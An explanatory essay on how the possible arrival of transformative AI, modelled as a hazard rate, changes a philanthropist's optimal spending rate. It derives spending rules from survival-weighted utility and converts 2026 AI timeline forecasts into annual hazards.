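# How the possible arrival of transformative AI changes the optimal pace of philanthropic spending

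## The choice between giving now and investing to give later

A philanthropist with an endowment decides each year how much to give away and how much to keep invested. Invested money grows, so a donor who waits can give more. But people who need help go without it in the meantime, and the money or the opportunities to use it well may be lost. Transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, makes the choice harder because its arrival may end the period in which donations do much good. A donor who takes that possibility seriously must spread the endowment over a period of unknown length, roughly as a retiree must do with savings.

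Large sums now depend on this choice. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the November 2026 share offering price. Fortune (2026) expects most newly rich AI donors to use a donor-advised fund, an account that provides the tax deduction immediately and lets the donor pick recipients later, so they would still have to decide when to give. Advice on when to give varies widely. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI does AI research. MacAskill's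 draft estimate was that a large donor might give 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, put the figure at 30–50%.

A donor with $10 million who can earn 5% a year after inflation will have $10 million × 1.05¹⁰ = $16.3 million after ten years. That would pay for 63% more malaria nets or researchers' salaries, provided these cost no more than they do today. After twenty years the donor will have $26.5 million. By this calculation, waiting longer always allows the donor to give more, and some donors have planned for very long waits. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) recounts that Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for 200 years. In 1990 Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million.

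### Why a patient donor gains by waiting

Investing to give later is worthwhile only if the endowment grows faster than the cost of doing good. The economist Philip Trammell framed the choice this way in a 2018 forum post, *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*. RPTP stands for the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which someone discounts a benefit merely because it comes later.

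In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*, Trammell explained why investment returns should usually outpace the rising cost of helping people. Suppose investors can turn $1.00 today into $1.06 next year, and helping someone will cost 4% more next year because people will be richer. If investors are indifferent between the two sums, they must be discounting next year's wellbeing by about 2%. A donor who values wellbeing equally in both years can earn the 6%, pay the extra 4%, and do about 2% more good by waiting a year. This advantage compounds as long as other people stay impatient, even if economic growth stops.

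Trammell deliberately took this to an extreme. If the donor's fund grows at 4.4% a year while typical investors in rich countries get 2% richer a year, then after 279 years the fund is about 165,000 times larger and the investors are about 250 times richer. Giving the fund to those investors would then create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. Trammell did not recommend this. The result also depends on the donor being utilitarian and on money continuing to add at least a little to the wellbeing of very rich people. Someone who gives extra moral weight to the badly off can reject it.

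The case for investing to give later depends on more than financial returns. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, compared donating $1 million immediately with investing it for ten years. It multiplied the financial return by the chance that the money would still reach good causes and by the change in how much good the best available grants do per dollar. Investing had a 70% chance of doing more good and did nine times as much good on average, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to almost 40. That average is uncertain because it depends mostly on experts' guesses about how much future research will improve the best grants. For donors who want to help people alive today, a field where researchers have already learned a lot, investing did 2.1 times as much good on average and had only a 50% chance of doing more good.

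Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that recipients could do the investing themselves. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people now, they could put it in a global index fund if they wanted more money later. If they would rather spend it now, a donor who invests it for them is overriding their preference. How much this matters depends on whose preferences count. Trammell's donor also cares about the recipients' descendants, who have no say in what the recipients do with the money.

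### Three ways transformative AI could end the usefulness of money

The interview with Trammell also covered threats to a patient fund: war, financial collapse, trustees who abandon the founder's aims, human extinction, and a future so rich that gifts achieve little. A fund would ordinarily face these risks over centuries, but TAI could bring the last two within years. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a biologist posting as ScienceMon (2025) reasoned that if superintelligence comes soon and goes horribly, they will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help that badly. Commenters added the possibility that people survive, and perhaps still need things, but money no longer gets anything done.

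Extinction is the simplest case, since no recipients would remain. Loss of human control would have a similar effect on a foundation even if people survived, because the people it could pay would no longer control what happens. Early grants for AI safety might also lower the chance of either disaster, which late grants cannot do.

If transformative AI makes poor people much richer, an extra dollar will help them less. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models both extinction and rapid growth as results of transformative AI, optimistically assumes growth of 30% a year. Output would then rise almost fourteenfold in a decade. If a poor family's income rose as much, and if the value of money to the family is logarithmic, an extra dollar would do about a fourteenth of the good it does now. But poor families' incomes might not keep pace with output. Caleb Maresca, replying to ScienceMon,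 worried that AI could displace almost all human labour, leaving billions of people in need while capital earned more than before. In that case, money saved until then would be especially useful. Maresca also doubted that a good outcome for humans would automatically be good for animals.

A change of regime could make a donor's savings useless even if the donor still has the money and recipients still need help. Private money is useful only while institutions honour it and spending it can still affect what happens. A superintelligent system, or whoever controlled one, might allocate resources without markets or fix the course of the future so that no donor could change it. Tristan Cook, in the same discussion, guessed that capital will probably not be useful after such a change, and was unsure how individual wealth would count even if AI carried out humanity's considered wishes.

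The three cases have much the same effect on money still unspent when TAI arrives. They differ in what happens to the good that earlier gifts have done. A child saved by a malaria net in 2027 would live on in an abundant world but would die in an extinction. TAI may also arrive without leading to any of the three. Forethought's episode covers reasons not to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for the threshold, as a hard deadline for spending.

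### Hazard, survival and the value of the next dollar

Trammell found it "a little suspicious" that people in so many different causes conclude that now is the best time to give. Transformative AI gives donors another reason to reach that conclusion, so it helps to quantify the urgency rather than rely on a feeling.

That number is the hazard rate, h, which is the chance that TAI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. If h stays at 10%, the probability that TAI has still not arrived, called the survival probability, is 90% after one year, 81% after two, and 35% after ten. If TAI has not arrived after ten years, the chance that it arrives in the eleventh is still 10%.

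The donor's money can also become useless for reasons unrelated to AI, such as seizure of assets or a change in the donor's values. The other discount rate, d, covers these risks. If d is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that the money still serves its purpose after ten years. A discount rate of this kind reflects risk, so a donor can use it while caring about people in 2040 as much as people today.

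Together the two rates leave a 32% chance that money invested now is still useful in ten years. If money is worthless once TAI arrives, the $16.3 million therefore shrinks to about $5.1 million in expectation, half of what the donor could have given at the start. Each year of waiting adds 5% and takes away almost 11%. A hazard of this size swamps the 2% yearly gain in Trammell's example, which a hazard of 2% would already cancel. It does not swamp everything. A 35% survival probability cuts the Founders Pledge average of nine to about three, which still favours investing, while the 2.1 for helping people alive today drops to 0.7. (If the experts behind those averages had already allowed for AI, this counts the risk twice.)

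Diminishing returns give the donor a reason to spread the $10 million over several years. The best grants are funded first, so an extra dollar does less good in a year when the donor gives more. The diminishing-returns parameter, eta, measures how fast the value falls. An extra dollar is worth an amount proportional to 1/(yearly spending)^eta. At eta = 0, every dollar does the same good, while at eta = 1, the logarithmic case, doubling a year's spending halves the value of an extra dollar. If eta is 1 and the donor moves one dollar from a year with $10 million of giving to the following year, with $1 million of giving, waiting reduces the dollar's expected value by about 6%, but an extra dollar does ten times as much good in the second year. The donor has to weigh this benefit against the hazard, which favors giving sooner, when choosing a spending rate, the share of current wealth to give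 away in a year.

### From Ramsey's nation to a donor with a hazard

The mathematics of this choice began with Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), which asked how much of its income a nation should save if it counts every generation equally. Ramsey thought discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". In his example, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300 of it. When he did allow discounting, and let the rate differ between families, the thrifty families eventually had all they could want, while the improvident were left at bare subsistence. Trammell's patient donor is at an early stage of that process. But Ramsey assumed that no misfortune would destroy the savings, and he named wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor he had neglected, because they destroy the principal along with the interest.

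Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, dealt with a misfortune of this sort for a single person. Most economists until then had let people die at a fixed, known date, according to *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*. Yaari's consumer does not know the date, and weights the enjoyment of each future year by the chance of being alive to have it. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, writes the quantity that this consumer maximises as

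∫ s(t) α(t) u(c(t)) dt, summed from now onward,

where s(t) is the probability of surviving to time t, α(t) is the markdown for mere lateness, and u(c(t)) is the value of consuming c(t). The consumer's total discount rate is then the hazard of death plus the rate of time preference. Put grants in place of consumption and the arrival of TAI in place of death, and a donor with no time preference at all still discounts future giving, at the rate h + d.

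Bommier criticises the formula for treating people as neutral towards risks that affect their whole lives. Someone who dislikes such risks will want to avoid a life that is both short and meagre, and so will discount the future by more than the hazard rate. By the same reasoning, a donor who would particularly hate for TAI to arrive early, before they had given much, should spend faster than the standard model implies.

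Some evidence suggests that savers respond to a shared threat in this way. Slemrod, in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, found that American private saving fell when the perceived danger of nuclear war rose, though he did not consider the tests conclusive. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) links a 10% rise in the share of people expecting a world war to a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower across twenty rich countries in 1981–84.

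Around 2020, writers on patient philanthropy applied these tools to charity. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concluded that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an early attempt to include AI, gave a peak spending rate of 3% a year if the median date for AGI is about 2050, and 5% a year for the first decade if the median is ten years away. Such rates depend on much besides the date, so it helps to build the model one piece at a time.

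The simplest model assumes a constant hazard and money that is worthless after TAI arrives, so a donor can find the spending rate with a few lines of algebra. Forecasters, however, usually give a timeline distribution, their probabilities for each possible arrival date, which the donor has to convert into a hazard for each year. The donor can then replace the assumption of worthlessness with an after-arrival value, b, the weight on money still held when TAI arrives relative to one year of giving before it. Grants also have a lead time, the years between making them and their intended effect, and some opportunities are closing windows, which disappear or become less cost-effective at a certain time whether or not TAI has arrived. The donor then replaces the 5% return with a conditional return, the return in worlds where TAI has not arrived yet, and accounts for other donors' plans. A fuller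 model of AI safety spending combines several of these factors, and global health and other causes need their own version of the hazard.

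## Calculating the spending rate when the hazard is constant

Suppose the hazard stays at 10% for as long as TAI has not arrived, and money is worthless afterwards. The donor needs a plan c(t), the amount to give per year at each time t if TAI is still absent. Weighting each date's giving by survival, as Yaari's consumer does, the donor chooses c(t) to maximise

∫ e^(−ht) × e^(−dt) × u(c(t)) dt, summed from now onward.

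The first factor is the survival probability and the second is the discount for all other risks. The usual choice for u(c), the value of giving at a rate of c, is c^(1−eta)/(1−eta), or log c when eta is 1. This form is common because it makes an extra dollar worth 1/c^eta.

The budget is a second equation. If W is the endowment and r the return,

dW/dt = rW − c.

The endowment grows by what it earns and shrinks by what the donor gives. It starts at $10 million and cannot fall below zero.

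### Why a constant hazard adds to the discount rate

Over a short period Δ, the probability that TAI does not arrive is 1 − hΔ, and the probability that none of the other risks occurs is 1 − dΔ. If the two are independent, the probability that neither happens is 1 − (h + d)Δ + hdΔ², and the last term becomes negligible as Δ shrinks. Multiplying this probability across all the periods in t years gives e^(−(h + d)t) in the limit. A donor with h = 10% and d = 1% therefore has the same problem as a donor who faces no risk and discounts at 11%.

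Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012), in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*, note that this step removes all randomness from a retiree's version of the problem. This happens because the plan only has to cover the case where the donor is still waiting.

This works only if the donor's choices don't affect the hazard and leftover money makes no difference after arrival. If the world after arrival has value V, then V adds the same amount to every plan's expected total, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. Under these two conditions, extinction and abundance lead to the same spending rate in this model.

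This shortcut usually doesn't work in models of ordinary households. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households also face an uncertain date for TAI, but they go on consuming after it, in an economy that grows faster and needs less human labour, so their wealth on that date still matters to them. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) gives an "AI singularity" the same probability in every period, as a constant hazard does, and separates extinction from other outcomes. Only extinction corresponds to the death of Yaari's consumer.

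### From the objective to a spending rate

If the plan is the best available, moving a dollar from one date to another cannot improve it. A dollar given now is worth 1/c(0)^eta. The same dollar invested until time t grows to e^(rt), counts with weight e^(−(d + h)t), and goes into a year in which the donor is already spending c(t), so it is worth e^((r − d − h)t)/c(t)^eta. Setting the two equal gives

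c(t) = c(0) × e^(gt), where g = (r − d − h)/eta.

Giving therefore grows over time if the return exceeds the total discount rate and shrinks if the return is lower. A higher eta makes either change slower. Huang and colleagues have the same expression for retirees, with the death rate in place of h. In one of their examples, a retiree with $100 in savings, a 2.5% return, a 2.5% discount rate and an eta of 4 spends $4.61 a year at age 65 and $3.59 at age 90. The retiree's cuts get steeper with age because the death rate rises, whereas a donor with a constant hazard cuts at a steady rate.

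That settles the shape of the plan, and the budget settles its level. To give a dollar at time t, the donor must set aside e^(−rt) dollars today. All the amounts set aside must add up to the endowment:

W(0) = c(0) × ∫ e^(−(r − g)t) dt = c(0)/(r − g).

The share of wealth to spend at the start is therefore r − g, which is

spending rate = [d + h + (eta − 1) × r] / eta.

The optimal share stays the same over time. If the donor spends a share r − g of the endowment each year, the endowment and the giving both grow at g, so the ratio between them is constant. This fits the assumption of a constant hazard, under which a donor who has waited ten years without seeing TAI is in the same position as on the first day, except with a different amount of money.

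The argument so far finds the best plan among those that satisfy the dollar-moving test. It is harder to prove that no other plan beats it. *An elementary approach to the Merton problem* (Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome, 2020) gives a short proof for every combination of parameters for which the problem has a solution. The Merton problem is to find how an investor with an endless horizon should spend and invest. The investor in the paper can also hold a risky asset, and the best fraction of wealth to hold in it depends on its expected return, its volatility and eta, but not on the discount rate. A constant hazard therefore changes how fast the donor should give but not how much investment risk to take, provided that the arrival of TAI is independent of investment returns.

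In the running example eta is 1, so the return cancels out and the spending rate is d + h, or 11%. The donor starts by giving at a rate of $1.1 million a year. The endowment earns 5% a year and the donor spends 11%, so the endowment and the giving both shrink by about 6% a year. If TAI has not arrived after ten years, the donor has $5.5 million left and is giving about $600,000 a year. Working in whole years instead of continuous time barely changes the spending rate. The chance of getting through a year is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, so the donor should give 1 − 0.891 = 10.9% of the endowment at the start of each year.

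### What the rule gives at a 5% return

The formula is easier to read in another arrangement:

spending rate = (1/eta) × (d + h) + (1 − 1/eta) × r.

For any eta of 1 or more, the spending rate is a weighted average of the total discount rate and the return. At eta = 1, it equals the total discount rate. At eta = 2, it is halfway between 11% and 5%, or 8%. With a very high eta, the donor gives little more than the investment income, because a lean year would do so much damage that keeping giving level is worth almost any sacrifice. The table applies the rule at d = 1% and r = 5%.

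| eta | Spending rate, h = 0 | Yearly change in giving, h = 0 | Spending rate, h = 10% | Yearly change in giving, h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no solution | – | 17% | −12% |
| 1 | 1% | +4% | 11% | −6% |
| 2 | 3% | +2% | 8% | −3% |

A 10% hazard multiplies the spending rate by eleven if value is logarithmic, but by less than three at eta = 2. It also reverses the order of the rows, so that a higher eta lowers the spending rate instead of raising it. Without the hazard, the return exceeds the discount rate and giving rises over time, so donors who dislike uneven giving (a high eta) spend more now than donors with a low eta. With the hazard, giving falls over time, so they spend less now than donors with a low eta. The order reverses at h = 4%, where the total discount rate equals the return and every donor gives 5% a year, a constant $500,000, whatever their eta.

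So the donor needs an estimate of eta. *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (Dickens, 2021) cites a survey in which experts disagreed widely, giving a mean of 1.35 and a median of 1.0. It also cites a review that found anything from 1 to 4 defensible. With the 10% hazard, the optimal spending rate is 9.4% a year if eta is 1.35 and 6.5% if it is 4. But these estimates describe how the value of money falls as people consume more, which may differ from how the value of donations falls as a field receives more funding. Eta could be lower than any of these estimates in a field with many equally good projects waiting for funds, and higher in a small field with three good organisations.

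Even a donor who follows the rule exactly will probably leave a lot unspent. With an 11% spending rate and a 10% hazard, the average endowment when TAI arrives is $6.25 million, leaving aside the other risks. At eta = 0.5, where the donor gives much faster, it is still about $4.5 million. A donor who does not know the date can avoid this only by having little to give if TAI comes late, even though the unspent money looks like a failure in hindsight. Because so much is left over, the result depends heavily on the assumption that leftover money is worthless.

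### When the model says to wait for ever

The empty cell in the table comes from a condition hidden in the derivation. The amounts set aside add up to a finite sum only if giving grows more slowly than the endowment's return, which means

d + h > (1 − eta) × r.

At eta = 0.5 and h = 0, the left side is 1% and the right side is 2.5%. If the donor postpones an entire plan by a year, the endowment earns 5% in the meantime, so every grant can be 5% larger. At eta = 0.5, a grant 5% larger does about 2.5% more good. The extra year of risk reduces the expected good by 1%, so postponing makes the plan about 1.5% better. No plan is optimal, because postponing it another year would always improve it, and a donor who waits forever does no good.

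Herdegen and colleagues show formally that when eta is below 1 and the formula gives zero or less, some plans have infinite value. With these numbers, giving any constant share of up to 3% a year has infinite total value, so the model no longer determines which plan is best.

A modest hazard prevents this. At eta = 0.5, a solution exists when h exceeds 1.5%, and at h = 2% the donor should spend 1% a year. At eta = 1 or above, with a positive return, a solution exists for any positive total discount rate.

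The empty cell is poor advice for a real donor, because nobody can count on earning 5% forever with a 1% risk of losing the use of the money. It suggests that one of the values the calculation holds constant must eventually change.

### What belongs in the other discount rate

Estimating the hazard h requires a forecast of TAI. The other discount rate, d, must be estimated too. Dickens tried to infer it from financial markets, since investors also discount the future. He solved the spending rule for the discount rate, using returns and growth in 16 countries from 1870 to 2015. The result averaged 4.1% if eta is 0.5, 2.5% if it is 1 and −2.3% if it is 3, and he concluded that the method could not determine the rate. Investors also have different reasons for discounting than altruists do. They care about dying before they can enjoy the money, which matters much less to an altruist, and they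 have no reason to worry that they will become less altruistic.

The remaining step is to build the spending rate from its parts, as Dickens did in an essay the year before. The right-hand column shows where each part goes when TAI is given its own hazard.

| Reason to discount | Dickens's yearly estimate (2020) | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% | d, with AI taken out |
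| Superintelligent AI | 0.001% to 3% | h |
| Economic collapse | no estimate | d, with AI taken out |
| Expropriation | 0% to 0.05% | d, with AI taken out |
| Value drift, institution | 0.5% | d |
| Value drift, individual | 10% | d |
| Changing opportunities | −10% to +10% | separate |

The evidence behind these numbers is uneven. For expropriation, Dickens counted nationwide seizures of assets in 23 major countries since 1900 and found two, in Russia and China, or about 0.05% a year when weighted by market size. The 0.5% for institutions rests on Trammell's quick look at foundations of the past thousand years and on an estimate of how often nations cease to exist. A commenter objected that survival is the wrong test, since the Catholic Church has lasted but promotes quite different things than it did in the eleventh century. The 10% for individuals comes from small surveys of people in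 the effective altruism movement, in which roughly half had dropped out or stopped reporting their donations after about five years, though some of them may still have been giving.

For a foundation, the non-AI components of d that have numerical estimates add up to about 0.55%, so the 1% in the running example leaves some room for the risk of economic collapse. An individual who accepted the 10% estimate for value drift would have a d of over 10%. With logarithmic value and a 10% hazard, the spending rate would then be about 20%, and value drift would be as large a reason to spend quickly as TAI. The donor can guard against value drift, though not against TAI, by putting the money in an institution that will keep to the original purpose.

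Dickens's entry for AI is the annual chance that superintelligent AI arrives and makes money useless, through extinction or abundance. For his upper figure of 2.97%, he assumes that its arrival would always make money useless. He takes the figure from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in 2020 gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2043. The running example replaces his entry with 10%, on the assumption that the arrival of TAI would always make money useless.

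### A discount on value and a loss of money

A risk belongs in the discount rate if it reduces the chance that spending will count at all, and in the return if it reduces the amount the donor has to spend. In reply to a reader, Dickens explained that extinction belongs in the discount rate because it multiplies the value of all future giving by the chance that anyone is there to benefit. A tax that takes part of the endowment belongs in the return. Dickens treats total expropriation as a discount because a donor can recover from a partial loss, but no later investment success can rebuild an endowment of zero.

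Assigning a risk to the wrong parameter can move the calculated spending rate in the wrong direction. A donor with eta = 2 and the 10% hazard should spend 8% a year. A further 2% annual chance that all giving becomes useless would raise d to 3% and the spending rate to 9%. A 2% annual levy on the endowment would instead lower r to 3% and the spending rate to 7%. With logarithmic value, the levy would leave the spending rate at 11%, although the donor would have less to give each year.

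The treatment of total expropriation is not fully consistent. After a seizure, unlike after an extinction, there are still needs to meet, but the donor gives nothing, which is infinitely bad under a logarithmic value function. Dickens acknowledged that the standard model does not make much sense here. The spending rule still holds because the donor cannot change the chance of a seizure, so this loss, like the value V of a world with TAI, is the same for every plan.

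Changes in giving opportunities fit the formula least well. Grants may do more good in future as researchers learn what works, or less as other donors fund the best projects. Dickens included these changes in the discount rate to keep the formula solvable, while saying that they did not really belong there. If the value of a year's giving rises by 10% a year however much the donor gives, the total discount rate falls by ten points. In the running example, that cuts the spending rate from 11% to 1%, and without the hazard there would be no solution. But if learning lets the donor buy the same results for 10% less money each year, it acts like a higher return, and with logarithmic value the spending rate does not change. A donor therefore needs to work out which kind of improvement they expect before entering a number. Neither kind can continue forever, since at some point there is little left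 to learn.

### Counting the same risk twice

Published estimates of extinction risk often include AI. Dickens drew on Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report, which put the chance of extinction in the next century at 0.13% without AI and at up to 10% from AI. He also used Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey, which gave a 19% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, including AI, or about 0.23% a year. A donor who includes the survey figure in d and then adds a separate hazard for TAI counts AI extinction twice.

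Dickens warned that his entries for extinction and AI might largely overlap, and his total reflects this, intentionally or not. He gave a total of 0.5% to 2.3% for an institution, before changes in opportunities, although the upper ends of his ranges add up to almost 3.8%. The 2.3% is roughly the sum of value drift, expropriation and a lower AI figure of 1.78%, with nothing added for extinction.

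At those levels the overlap hardly matters next to a 10% hazard, but it matters a great deal for a donor who thinks AI is very dangerous. Suppose the donor expects half of all TAI arrivals to end in extinction. The yearly risk of extinction from AI is then 5%, which is already included in the 10%. Adding it again raises the total from 11% to 16%, and the pace of first-year giving from $1.1 million to $1.6 million. The donor can also double-count a stock market collapse or a seizure of private wealth that they expect only as a result of TAI. To avoid this, the donor can estimate d for a world in which TAI never arrives and let h cover everything that TAI would cause.

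Dickens's 2020 essay gives a formula for the total value a donor achieves by spending at the wrong rate, when value is logarithmic. He used it to argue that better estimates of the discount rate could be among the most valuable things to fund. A commenter pointed out that the result depended on setting the starting wealth to 1. Expressing the loss as a share of the endowment avoids that problem. Spending at k times the correct rate does as much harm as losing a share 1 − k × e^(1 − k) of the endowment at the start.

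For the donor who spends 16% instead of 11%, that share is about 8%. It is 26% for a donor who spends at double the correct rate, 18% for one who spends at half the correct rate, and 77% for one who ignores TAI and spends 1% a year. Double counting is therefore worth avoiding, but it does much less damage than ignoring a hazard of this size.

### Reading the rate as a share of starting wealth

The rule gives the share of the endowment's current value to spend each year. A donor who takes 11% to mean $1.1 million every year will spend the right amount at first but too much as the endowment shrinks. At a 5% return, the money runs out after a little more than twelve years, and there is about a 28% chance that TAI will still not have arrived by then.

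When the hazard is low, the same misreading makes the donor give too little. If h is 0 and eta is 1, the spending rate is 1% and the endowment grows by 4% a year. After thirty years it is worth $33.2 million, and the donor should be giving $332,000 a year. A donor who fixed the amount at 1% of the original $10 million would still be giving $100,000.

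## Turning an AI forecast into a hazard rate

Nearly all of the 11% spending rate in the running example comes from the 10% hazard, but forecasters rarely state a hazard. Most give a median, the date by which they think TAI is as likely as not to have arrived. If the hazard is constant, the survival probability after t years is e^(−ht), and the median is the time at which it reaches one half. Solving for h gives

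h = ln 2 / (years to the median) ≈ 0.69 / (years to the median).

A median seven years away therefore means a hazard of 9.9% a year. The donor in the running example is in effect giving even odds, in December 2026, that TAI arrives by late 2033. If a forecaster instead gives a probability p of arrival within t years, the hazard is −ln(1 − p)/t.

An annual hazard rate h is close to the chance of arrival within a year only when h is low. The exact chance is 1 − e^(−h), which is 9.5% when h = 0.1 and 59% when h = 0.9.

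### What the forecasts of 2026 imply

One of the fastest forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The start of 2028 was less than fourteen months away, so the hazard rate is between 0.38 and 0.92 a year. A donor with logarithmic value who treats that milestone as TAI should give away money at a rate of 39% to 93% a year.

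The slower forecasts come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are forecasters with unusually good records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Those dates imply annual hazards of 2.9% and 3.3%. But the panelists gave them on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the annual hazard up to 2050 falls to 2.1%.

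The definitions explain some of this gap, but probably not most. The AI Futures Project sets the higher bar for ability. The panel's AGI has to outperform only the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks. However, it must also be commercially available at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. If these conditions add five years, the AI Futures Project's roughly even odds before 2028 become roughly even odds before 2033. That is a hazard of 0.11, still almost four times the panel's.

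Neither milestone is quite TAI, but the panel also answered a closer question, about how AI in 2040 will rank among technologies by its impact on society. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance of an impact comparable to agriculture's and an 11% chance of one comparable to the rise of humans. The combined 35% implies a hazard rate of about 3% a year. If AI comparable to electricity also counts as TAI, the probability by 2040 doubles to 70% and the hazard rate is almost 9%. Electricity did not make donations useless, so 3% is the better figure for this purpose. The same experts gave strictly defined AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, so they apparently think AI could have an impact at least as large as agriculture's without meeting that definition.

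In the autumn, after the panel had answered, the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues call this estimate their biggest reason for changing their forecast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

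Other forecasters have responded to the METR estimate more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can fully take over AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If that means 40%, the hazard is about 0.46 a year. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which implies a hazard of roughly 0.2 a year if 2030 is his median. Most of the newest forecasts imply a higher hazard than the running example, while the panel's forecasts imply a lower one.

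A donor also has to decide which event would make money stop being useful. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when a capable system exists, the date when it affects the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. If TAI goes badly, grants stop mattering at the point of no return, perhaps before most people notice anything. If it goes well, they stop mattering once the benefits have spread. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a shorter median gap between human-level and superhuman AI than between human-level AI and its spread through the economy. A donor who expects abundance should therefore use a later date than one who expects a loss of control.

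### Why the hazard rises and then falls

A single median cannot show whether the hazard changes over time. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave 10%, 50% and 90% dates for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Applying the conversion separately to the stretch between each pair of dates gives these yearly hazards:

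| Forecaster | Median | Until the 10% date | From 10% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

All three hazards rise and then fall, though Kokotajlo's barely falls. The expert panel's hazard also rises and then falls, but over a longer period. It is 1.7% until 2039, about 2.7% from then until 2065, and 2.0% from then until 2100.

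The hazard rate rises at first because developers still have problems to solve, and even people who expect TAI soon don't expect it immediately.

The hazard rate later falls partly because progress depends on inputs that cannot keep growing at the current pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training compute and in the human workforce to slow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also forecasts that compute growth will probably start to slow about four years after it was written. If TAI does not arrive while these inputs are growing quickly, it is less likely to arrive in any given later year.

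The hazard can also fall without any change in the pace of progress, because the forecaster learns from the delay. Someone who thinks TAI might need only a little more computing power, or might need several new ideas, becomes more confident that it needs new ideas with each year that passes without TAI. Ord (2026) notes in *Broad Timelines* that forecasts typically have heavy tails, meaning a substantial probability of very late arrival, even when the forecaster expects TAI soon.

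A common way to represent such a forecast is the lognormal distribution, which makes arrival within half the median time as likely as arrival after twice the median time. The parameter sigma sets its width. With a median of seven years and a sigma of 0.7, the hazard rate is about 1% a year at the end of the first year, peaks at 16.5% in the ninth and falls to 14% by the twentieth.

### Spending one divided by the expected remaining years

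When value is logarithmic, a changing hazard makes the spending rule only slightly harder to derive. Let S(t) be the survival probability, which can now have any shape, and leave out the other discount rate for the moment. As with a constant hazard, moving a dollar from one date to another cannot improve the best plan, which now gives

c(t) = c(0) × S(t) × e^(rt).

To make that gift, the donor must set aside c(t) × e^(−rt) today, which is just c(0) × S(t). The return has cancelled. The donor earmarks money for each future year in proportion to the chance of reaching it without TAI. These amounts must add up to the endowment, so W = c(0) × ∫ S(t) dt. The integral is the expected number of years until TAI, because each future year adds its own chance of counting. Therefore

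spending rate = 1 / (expected remaining years).

A constant hazard of 10% a year gives an expected wait of ten years and a spending rate of 10%. The expected wait is longer than the seven-year median because TAI might arrive very late. To include other risks with a combined annual rate d, the donor multiplies S(t), the probability that TAI has not arrived by year t, by e^(−dt) before summing over the years. With d = 1%, the spending rate rises to 11%.

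Calculating a hazard rate from the median alone can be badly wrong when a forecast has a heavy tail. Suppose the Automated Coder were TAI, and the hazard stayed at its last value after the date by which each forecaster gives a 90% chance of arrival. The medians alone would imply spending rates of 55% for Kokotajlo, 29% for Halstead and 20% for Lifland, while the full forecasts imply 58%, 12% and 7%. Lifland's rate is so much lower because Lifland gives a 10% chance that the milestone comes after October 2070. Lifland's expected wait is about fifteen years, even though the median is less than three and a half years away.

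If there is any chance that TAI never arrives, the expected wait is infinite and the rule without d gives a spending rate of zero. The rule therefore needs d, the other discount rate. With d at 1%, even a donor certain that TAI will never come counts only 100 remaining years. The expert panel's forecast, which leaves a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, gives a spending rate of about 3% at that discount rate.

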